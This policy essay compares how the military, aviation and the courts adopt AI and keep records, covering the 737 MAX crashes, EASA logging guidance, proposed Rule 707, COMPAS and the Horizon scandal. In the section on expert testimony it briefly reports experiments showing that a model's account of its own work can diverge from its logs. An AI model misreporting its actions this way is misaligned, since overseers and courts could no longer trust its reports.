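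The US military has meanwhile made speed its explicit aim. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports. He has also described barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hunt's preliminary finding in 2020 was that military avionics had adopted automation even more cautiously than commercial aviation. Avionics is only a small part of what Hegseth's policy covers, but the military can no longer be counted on to be as cautious as it was.

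Competition is a strong argument against one army waiting alone, but a weaker argument for deploying untested systems, because adopting a weapon early gives no advantage over a rival if the weapon fails in combat. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by how fast the military adopts new technology, not by whether the technology works.

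Competition has even less bearing on courts, police and welfare offices, because no foreign power gains if a county court takes two more years to adopt an AI system for small claims. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, argue that accidents from careless adoption mostly hurt the country that was careless. They compare this to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Governments may still hurry for domestic reasons, such as making policing cheaper. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's Home Office announced a £140 million investment in police AI in January 2026.

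Another, more general objection to bans is that they restrict people before anyone has shown harm. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a restriction needs more justification if it is based on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They are discussing limits on which AI models companies may release. A statute that stopped police from using risk profiling would do fairly well on these tests, because it would respond to harms that Amnesty and others have documented, it would mainly restrict the agency doing the profiling, and a legislature would have to pass it.

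### The same records everywhere

The last alternative is not to rank sectors. Every organization using AI for high-stakes decisions would have to keep the same kinds of records. Each use could begin once its operator showed that outsiders could read the records and that someone would act on errors. A diabetes clinic might qualify before a court, and some courts might qualify before others.

The best argument for ordering by task is that sectors are the wrong unit. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that calling a whole domain such as insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, because risk may vary far more between tasks within a domain than between domains. In the same office, one AI might turn scanned forms into text while another decides who gets benefits. A sector-by-sector order would allow both at once or delay both, and it would give no guidance on tasks that don't exist yet.

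Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures that would work in any sector, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, mandatory reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection. They do not propose a universal logging rule. Forethought comes closer to proposing one, but only for government, where it wants some requirements to cover every AI system an agency uses.

A duty that applies to everyone may require very little. Legislators would have to write a rule that both a rural clinic and an air force could follow, and the easiest way to do that is to ask only for what the least prepared organization can manage. Even within aviation, the FAA doubts that a single guideline could define one type of evidence for all AI applications. The EU's general logging duty suggests that the worry is realistic, since it does not require logs to reveal tampering.

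Strict uniform rules could also discourage companies from monitoring their AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize laws that recognize only two kinds of decision, those a machine makes alone and those a human approves. Under such laws, a company that monitors its system and steps in only when needed might face the same paperwork as one with no oversight.

The FAA puts every aircraft function through the same assessment but requires more proof where a failure would be worse. A general law on AI records could likewise require a short log for a scheduling tool and a full, tamper-evident one for a system that renews prescriptions. This would address some of these problems, but it would not supply the clinic with experienced investigators.

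### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one sector to another.

1. **Do existing records capture the AI's part in a decision?** If aviation and the courts need new logs as much as medicine does, their head start consists of their investigators and procedures. The case for common rules becomes stronger.
2. **Who can read the record?** Those who would put armies first and those who would put them last can agree that armies record a great deal. They disagree about whether anyone outside the chain of command will see it.
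3. **Does privacy law block review in medicine, or only limit who may carry it out?** If qualified reviewers can get at patients' records, the main reason for making medicine wait disappears, and the lives lost to delay count for more.
4. **Can a sector add records after it has started using AI?** If it can, a government could take the benefits now and improve the logs as it went along. If companies and agencies resist new duties once a system is running, or if the early cases are the ones that matter most, the records have to come first.
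5. **How fast do errors show?** Starting with small tasks works only if mistakes surface before the organization moves on to larger ones, which is far likelier in air traffic control than in the courts.
6. **Does anyone control the order?** The FAA can hold back an aircraft system, but no single authority decides whether a court, a clinic and an army start this year or next. Where nobody can enforce a sequence, rules that apply whenever a sector happens to start are worth more than a good ranking.

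## How much of aviation's safety comes from its records

People who want better records for AI often cite aviation, but an airliner also has two trained pilots, spare hydraulic systems and a manufacturer that spent years proving the design to a regulator. If those protections account for most of aviation's safety, an AI introduced there would gain less from the sector's records than supporters of the records-first argument suppose.

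### From the recorder to the repair

Every airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine settings and control positions. US rules require 88 kinds of measurement on newer airliners, and many aircraft record over a thousand. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the pilots' speech, their radio calls and the sounds around them, and for many years it held only the last two hours.

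Until recently, even aviation had an obvious gap in how long it kept records. A cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours can lose the audio investigators need. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder, and it recorded over the whole emergency. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour voice recorders and gave airlines six years to fit them to existing aircraft.

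Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, governs what happens after a crash. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. No single government or company controls the evidence. Investigators aim for a preliminary report within 30 days. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that an official safety investigation tries to prevent future accidents and does not establish individual responsibility.

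Investigators can recommend changes but can't order them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying an aircraft. This separation lets the NTSB criticize the FAA, but it also means that correction depends on the FAA agreeing with the NTSB.

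Crashes are too rare to be the only source of lessons. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington Dulles misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976 because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

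A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. ASRS now receives around 100,000 reports a year. They contain only what people noticed and chose to report, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A pilot can report bad advice from an AI only after recognizing that it was bad.

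Airlines also search the data from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. EASA requires this monitoring for some categories of large aircraft. It can reveal hazards that no pilot has reported, but someone has to look for them and have the authority to remove them.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed existing data and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had these records before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

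### What else keeps airliners safe

US general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, offers a rough comparison with the airlines. The NTSB investigates its crashes too, the FAA orders repairs to its planes, and its pilots can report to ASRS. Yet it has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. US passenger airlines flew more than 200 million hours between February 2009 and January 2025 without a major fatal crash. At the general aviation rate, they would have had about 2,000 fatal accidents.

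Investigation and confidential reporting therefore can't explain most of the airlines' safety record. Airliners have recorders and routine data analysis, which most small planes lack, but they also have professional crews, more reliable engines and dispatchers who watch the weather, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the recorders contribute.

The FAA credits aviation's safety to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and managing risks in service. Records matter most to the last of these. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting, but the paper simulates the market for AI benchmarks and discusses aviation only in passing. Neither the paper nor the FAA tries to measure how much each part contributes.

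It may be impossible to divide the credit for aviation's safety between its records and its other protections, because the records also improve those protections. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into the Florida Everglades while its crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear light. The flight data showed a gentle descent, and the voice recording showed that nobody was watching the altitude. Beginning in about 1981, almost a decade after the crash, findings like this led airlines to train crews to divide tasks and challenge one another. Pilots trained this way are safer on every flight, including those that are never investigated.

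Crashes are also impossible to overlook, even without a recorder, and the publicity gives companies a strong motive to prevent the next one. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports Will Hunt's finding that aviation companies avoid competing over safety because any accident makes travelers nervous about the whole industry. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus retracted it. A welfare office that copied all of aviation's logging rules would still lack an event like a crash that makes its mistakes obvious.

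### One failure in a billion hours

Certification makes aircraft safer before there are any flight records to study. A manufacturer has to show that any catastrophic system failure, usually one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people in it, is "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

They arrived at the figure by working backwards. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that a typical airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them:

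10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. An airliner that only just met it for all 100 kinds would still have a catastrophic system failure about once in ten million hours. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Engineers meet such targets mainly through redundancy. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But two copies of the same neural network, given the same image, will make the same mistake, so the second copy protects against a broken circuit but not against a gap in the training data.

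Ordinary software has the same weakness, and regulators rely on strict development and testing rather than assigning it a failure probability. That process includes tracing code to requirements, which is impossible with learned systems. Flight records can't replace that evidence, because nobody could fly enough hours to confirm such a low failure rate before putting the system into service.

### The 737 MAX

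Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that it would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

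Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. It showed that the two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees and that something kept commanding the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up. On November 7, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. By then, aviation's record-keeping system had captured the data, preserved it and made it available.

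The directive required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If the nose kept dropping, pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The FAA left the software unchanged and the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a permanent fix. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

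On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, MCAS also activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the stabilizer motor as instructed, but couldn't move the stabilizer by hand and eventually turned the motor back on. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll of the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other major regulators had done so. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

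The FAA therefore failed to correct the problem between the two crashes, though it knew which system was involved and had the power to ground the aircraft. It chose a remedy that depended on pilots reacting correctly within seconds in a cockpit full of alarms. Better recorders would not have changed this decision.

Other steps had failed earlier. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by switching off the motor. Their entry in the maintenance log listed some of the warnings but left out the switch-off, so the next crew did not learn what had saved them. Boeing also had a record from years before of a test pilot taking more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and judging the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA. The FAA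 therefore lacked the record during certification, when a fix would have been cheapest.

The case also weakens one of Hunt's conclusions. In 2020 he found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety as aviation adopted automation, and Gupta describes a "gentle race to the top". The MAX crashes support him in one respect, since they led to heavy fines, lost orders and damage to Boeing's reputation. But Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, and the threat of a backlash didn't outweigh it.

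### Where aviation uses machine learning now

EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that aviation was exploring AI to assist pilots and controllers, predict maintenance needs and analyze safety data. EASA expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

One important but little-noticed exception is ACAS X, the newest standard for the collision-avoidance system on airliners. The system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and airlines train pilots to follow it even if a controller says otherwise, so the stakes are high. According to the FAA, ACAS X replaces hand-designed rules with risk models developed through machine learning. It is unusually testable because the finished logic is a fixed table that engineers can run against millions of simulated encounters.

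Neural networks in the cockpit have progressed slowly. The Swiss company Daedalean developed one for small planes that only warns the pilot of nearby aircraft it detects in camera images. Its partner Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the companies hoped for approval by early 2025, but AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* described them as still working toward it in June 2025.

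The FAA deployed its own planning tool, SMART, much faster. According to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026), the agency had not announced a vendor in mid-June 2026, and an FAA adviser said key details of what the tool would do still needed defining. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract on June 22. Limited operations began on September 21, and the nationwide expansion followed on November 10, less than five months after the contract.

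SMART has several layers of human review. Specialists in Washington examine its output and send recommendations to a command center in Virginia. The center passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The adviser quoted by CAPA called SMART a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. A participant in the wider FAA project said that it was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*). But lawmakers asked in October how the FAA had tested SMART for safety and trained its staff, and Pope notes that the agency's November announcement did not address those questions.

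### Whether good oversight makes aviation late

Aviation regulators have no general ban on AI. The FAA expects its existing rules to cover "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service. Those rules require equipment to do its job without creating unacceptable hazards. The agency works out what evidence each project needs, and every updated version needs a new safety assessment. It treats "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, as a research topic.

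Approval in principle helps a manufacturer little if it doesn't know what proof to offer. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page says safety assurance for AI systems can't rely on traditional methods. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify them confidently for uses such as flight control.

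EASA has gone further in specifying what it wants. It sorts AI into three levels: tools that assist a person (level 1), systems that act under human oversight (level 2), and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (level 3). Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. In June 2026 it published a draft that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). It had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), these left room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", and a second proposal was to apply them to each part of aviation.

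Hunt attributed slow adoption partly to finances. Certification takes so long that companies wait years for a return, which airlines with thin profit margins can't easily afford. Companies also hesitate to deploy AI before standards exist. This explanation fits the Daedalean system well but doesn't fit SMART at all.

The difference lies largely in who has to approve what, and aviation has adopted AI more slowly where oversight is stricter. Daedalean's product is aircraft equipment, so it has to pass certification. SMART belongs to the FAA, whose AI roadmap does not cover the use of AI to make airspace more efficient. Europe has a similar imbalance. According to EASA's 2024 guidance, flight decks have detailed rules on designing equipment to prevent human error, but air traffic management has no such requirements for new technology.

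This is some evidence that good oversight makes a sector adopt AI late, but it isn't conclusive. Failing to detect an aircraft is also more dangerous than choosing a poor route, so regulators would have reason to move more slowly on the Daedalean system even if both systems went through the same process. Either way, a government that decided to start with aviation would mostly get planning and maintenance tools. AI would still come late to decisions that could kill people, because the officials whose experience makes aviation attractive insist on proof first.

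### Aviation's privacy bargain

Some aviation records are private too, although people usually contrast aviation's wealth of records with medicine's privacy limits. Under US law, the NTSB may not release cockpit audio, though it may publish relevant parts of a transcript. The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Under Annex 13, countries should reserve such recordings for safety investigations unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to future investigations.

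These limits are part of why pilots tolerate cockpit microphones, and ASRS depends on a similar promise. In both cases, the people most likely to be embarrassed by the information have some assurance about who will use it and for what. Aviation shows that a sector can keep its records from the public and from employers and still learn from them, as long as an independent investigator has access.

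The bargain has also left gaps in the records. The NTSB has recommended cockpit cameras since 2000, but pilots' unions have opposed them and the FAA has never required them. AI makes this dispute more important because EASA's guidance suggests that investigating how a person and an AI worked together could require images of the user's actions at the workstation.

### What a flight recorder would miss

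The Lion Air recorder was so informative partly because MCAS was simple. It took in a few numbers, and one of them was wrong. Investigators could compare the sensor readings with the nose-down commands and trace the result to Boeing engineers' decision to rely on a single sensor.

Suppose a small plane with a camera-based warning system collides with a glider. A conventional flight data recorder would show that the pilot never turned. The glider might have been outside the camera's view, the network might have missed it in the image, or the pilot might have ignored a warning. The flight data would look the same in all three cases, although each needs a different remedy.

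EASA's guidance is meant to close this gap. Under it, designers should record enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify any point where cooperation between the person and the system broke down. They should also record whether conditions stayed within the range for which the system's performance is guaranteed, and the system's confidence level for its output. Recording should start automatically, and an airborne system should store its recordings in memory that can survive a crash.

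This takes far more storage than today's recorders have. A widely used format saves up to 1,024 twelve-bit numbers a second, or about 138 megabytes in 25 hours. A single high-definition camera taking ten uncompressed color images a second would produce that much data in a little over two seconds. Compression helps, but it can discard the faint detail that the network missed, so designers have to decide in advance what an investigator will need.

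With the full inputs and the same version of the software, investigators could rerun a learned system and see it miss the glider again, but they might still not find out why. The FAA says that nothing beyond a network's inputs and outputs explains its internal workings, so there may be no equivalent of the single-sensor decision for them to find. The European pilots' association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers AI unsuitable for such uses if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions.

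A neural network would also be harder to correct. Boeing could change MCAS to compare two sensors and then test that change. The developer of a neural network would probably retrain it on more images of gliders, which might make it worse at spotting helicopters. The FAA would want the whole new version assessed before anyone flew with it. Until then, it would face the same choice as in November 2018, between grounding the system and asking pilots to watch for its mistakes.

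## Whether rules of evidence can test AI in the courts

Aviation regulators can ground a system when they don't understand why it failed, but a judge who doesn't understand a piece of evidence still has to decide the case. Courts have therefore developed ways to test proof that judges and jurors can't check themselves, such as a DNA comparison. These tests are part of the rules of evidence, which determine what a court may consider as proof. They are one of the better reasons to think courts are ready for AI, but they cover only what a party offers as proof, and AI also enters courts in two other ways.

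### What the court record holds

A police officer might testify that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a face in a security video. A judge might consult a risk score before sentencing, or read an AI's summary of the papers before a hearing. An AI might also write the first draft of a ruling.

| Use of AI | What the court record normally holds | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
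| Evidence from a party | The output, any testimony about it, and the judge's decision to admit or exclude it | The other side, before and during the trial |
| Advice to the judge | The score or report if someone filed it, and otherwise nothing | The parties, if they know about it |
| A draft of the decision | The final ruling | The loser, who can attack the ruling but never sees the draft |

In US federal courts, the record on appeal consists of the papers and exhibits filed in the case, the transcript and the list of docket entries. A judge's drafts, notes and exchanges with law clerks are not part of it. Since a 1941 Supreme Court ruling, lawyers have normally been unable to question judges about how they reached a decision. Federal judges also own their chambers' working papers and may destroy them. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the courts.

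Judges deliberate in secret, which lets them try out an argument in a draft and abandon it. A judge's exchange with a chatbot is normally as private as a talk with a clerk. The public file on a dispute can therefore be extensive without showing that AI helped decide it.

### The test for expert witnesses

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses. The party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. Judges who apply the rule often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs.

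If an expert relies on AI, the AI must also pass Rule 702's test for expert testimony. If no expert testifies, a court might currently ask only for enough evidence that a jury could find the AI's output authentic, which is a much lower standard. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, gives the example of a facial recognition match offered by someone who merely "pressed the button".

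The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the four tests of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. For a face match, the judge would ask whether the image was good enough, whether the developer trained the software on people like the defendant, and whether anyone had validated it under similar conditions. The fourth test, reliable application, can matter even when the software is excellent. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a police search of five million faces would produce about 50 false matches, so a match alone would be weak evidence.

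In May 2026 the committee revised its draft to cover only AI. The original had covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters found too broad. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

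Even under the draft rule, nobody can cross-examine an AI process at trial. A lawyer can ask a human expert about an awkward earlier case and let the jury watch the expert answer. A lawyer could also question a chatbot, but it would reply with newly generated text, and Shin's experiments showed how far a model's account of its work can differ from the log. Once an expert has persuaded the judge to admit the output, the party could present it to the jury without an expert. The rule's draft note therefore suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Even an expert who does testify may know only how the system performed in tests, not why it produced this particular output.

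Under the note, a court should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain the process behind it, but the party offering it can still get it admitted by showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. This seems a sensible compromise, since doctors prescribe some drugs on the strength of trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

Under the same note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. A company whose customers want to use its system's output in court would have a commercial reason to keep logs and give outside testers access. If judges applied the rule strictly, it would improve record-keeping well beyond the courtroom.

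### A rule with no date

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on Rule 707 in May 2026 and chose to have technology experts examine the draft in the fall. It had by then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

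The Justice Department opposed the rule. It believes courts can already handle AI evidence under existing rules, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department has an interest in the outcome because, as the federal prosecutor, it would often have to find and pay for the expert. Litigators warned that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

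The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks American evidence rules are mostly adequate, but that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), proposes treating such statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court, with many exceptions, and Bellin would extend both the rule and its exceptions to AI. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably didn't fit, since its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court. Bellin's approach would settle the easy cases quickly, but Rule 707 is a more direct test of whether the system works.

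The committee met again in Boston on October 15. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, had described the planned symposium as a chance to decide whether the AI rules were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee, which must approve any draft, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Before the October meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

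The Canadian province of Ontario may move faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

### Fakes that nobody challenges

The US committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes and is holding it in reserve. Under the working draft of Rule 901(c), a party who claimed that a recording was fabricated with AI would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

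The committee hesitated because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (about 1.6%) had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake. But the survey could not count deepfakes that went unchallenged.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to the federal indictment of a person in Texas. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The committee learned of the case from a judge's survey response. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that a forgery can lead to criminal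 charges without a court ruling on its authenticity.

Detection software may not help much. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson told the Boston meeting that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images reliably in the future. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight signs that could support a challenge. Brinsa counts at least six that concern the file's history or other evidence, such as missing metadata or a gap in the chain of custody. Exposing a fake will therefore often require records from the phone, company or police force that handled the file.

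### Decisions the rules don't reach

Even a strict Rule 707 would not cover many decisions that deprive people of their liberty. Apart from the rules on privilege, the federal rules of evidence do not apply to grand juries, search and arrest warrants, bail or sentencing. More than nine in ten convictions in the United States also come from guilty pleas, so no jury hears the evidence in those cases.

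Police can use AI early in a case without anyone offering its output as evidence in court. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry video still, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. That identification supported the arrest warrant. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case without a trial, so rules about trial evidence could not have protected him.

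In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*, a case about a criminal sentence. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment and sentenced him to six years in prison.

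Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company treated its formula as a trade secret. The court ruled against him because he could check the inputs, which were mostly his own answers and his criminal record, and because the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. It also required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders. Under the ruling, judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

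Checking the inputs finds only some errors, because it doesn't show how much weight the formula gave each input. A judge who is warned that a score might be unreliable, but not by how much, can't tell how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument, the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked.

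People outside the courts tested COMPAS without access to its formula. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and compared the scores with later arrests. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same data to show that people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, predicted later arrests about as well as COMPAS, as did a simple formula based on age and number of previous convictions. Trade secrecy had kept Loomis from learning why he got his score, but it didn't prevent outsiders from estimating how often such scores are wrong. Those estimates have gaps because nobody can see what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them.

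### When courts presume the computer is right

In the British Post Office scandal, criminal courts heard the output of ordinary accounting software as evidence. The software, called Horizon, was built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, and the Post Office installed it in its branches from 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held the people who ran the branches liable for them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of these people, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

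Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to prove that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, found this requirement burdensome and recommended its repeal. After Parliament repealed it, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

Defendants had no practical way to produce that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon, but the court let the trial go ahead without it. Many others pleaded guilty because they couldn't explain the missing money.

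The failure was one of access, because the party that wanted convictions controlled the records. The error log reached court only through a civil suit by 555 claimants, and in December 2019 the judge found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that, leaving claimants with an average of roughly £21,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

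The presumption was still in force after the convictions had been overturned, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice was still asking for evidence on whether and how to change it. The ministry suggested exempting routine material, such as breathalyzer readings and text messages, from any change, because a general duty to prove that every device works could bring back the problems that led to the repeal. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed a compromise in which a party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors and how its operator maintained it. The other side could then decide whether to ask for more disclosure.

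Rule 707 would place the burden on the party that has the system or chose to rely on it, as Horizon suggests it should. The Justice Department's objection that existing rules suffice is harder to accept after Horizon. English courts had rules that let defendants challenge the computer, but they were little use while the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the evidence.

### When a defendant gets the code

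Some American courts have let defendants see how a program works, usually under an order that keeps the code from competitors. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the city's medical examiner to disclose the source code of a program that analyzed mixtures of DNA. The defense expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user. The medical examiner's office defended the program, but nobody outside the office could have known to ask about the dropped data without reading the code.

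In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's expert access to the code of another DNA program, TrueAllele. Its developer had argued that a review would be impractical because the program had about 170,000 lines and a person could read about ten an hour. At that rate, one person would need eight and a half years of full-time work to read it all.

These cases weaken the claim that trade secrecy bars testing, since a judge can order access and protect the secret. However, access to code helps much less with a large neural network, whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that a reader can't interpret. The defense would have to rerun the system on altered inputs, which takes a court order and someone who knows what to try, and a defendant with an overworked public lawyer may get neither.

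### AI in judges' chambers

In a Northwestern University study, 60% of the federal judges surveyed said they had used AI for judicial work, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*. Law360 infers that more than half of all federal judges are at least experimenting with AI, which holds only if the judges who answered were typical. The figure also doesn't separate judges who ask for summaries from those who ask for drafts. Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* lists document summaries and questions for oral argument among the common uses, and quotes the former federal judge Katherine Forrest on the "incredibly high variability" in judges' tools and training.

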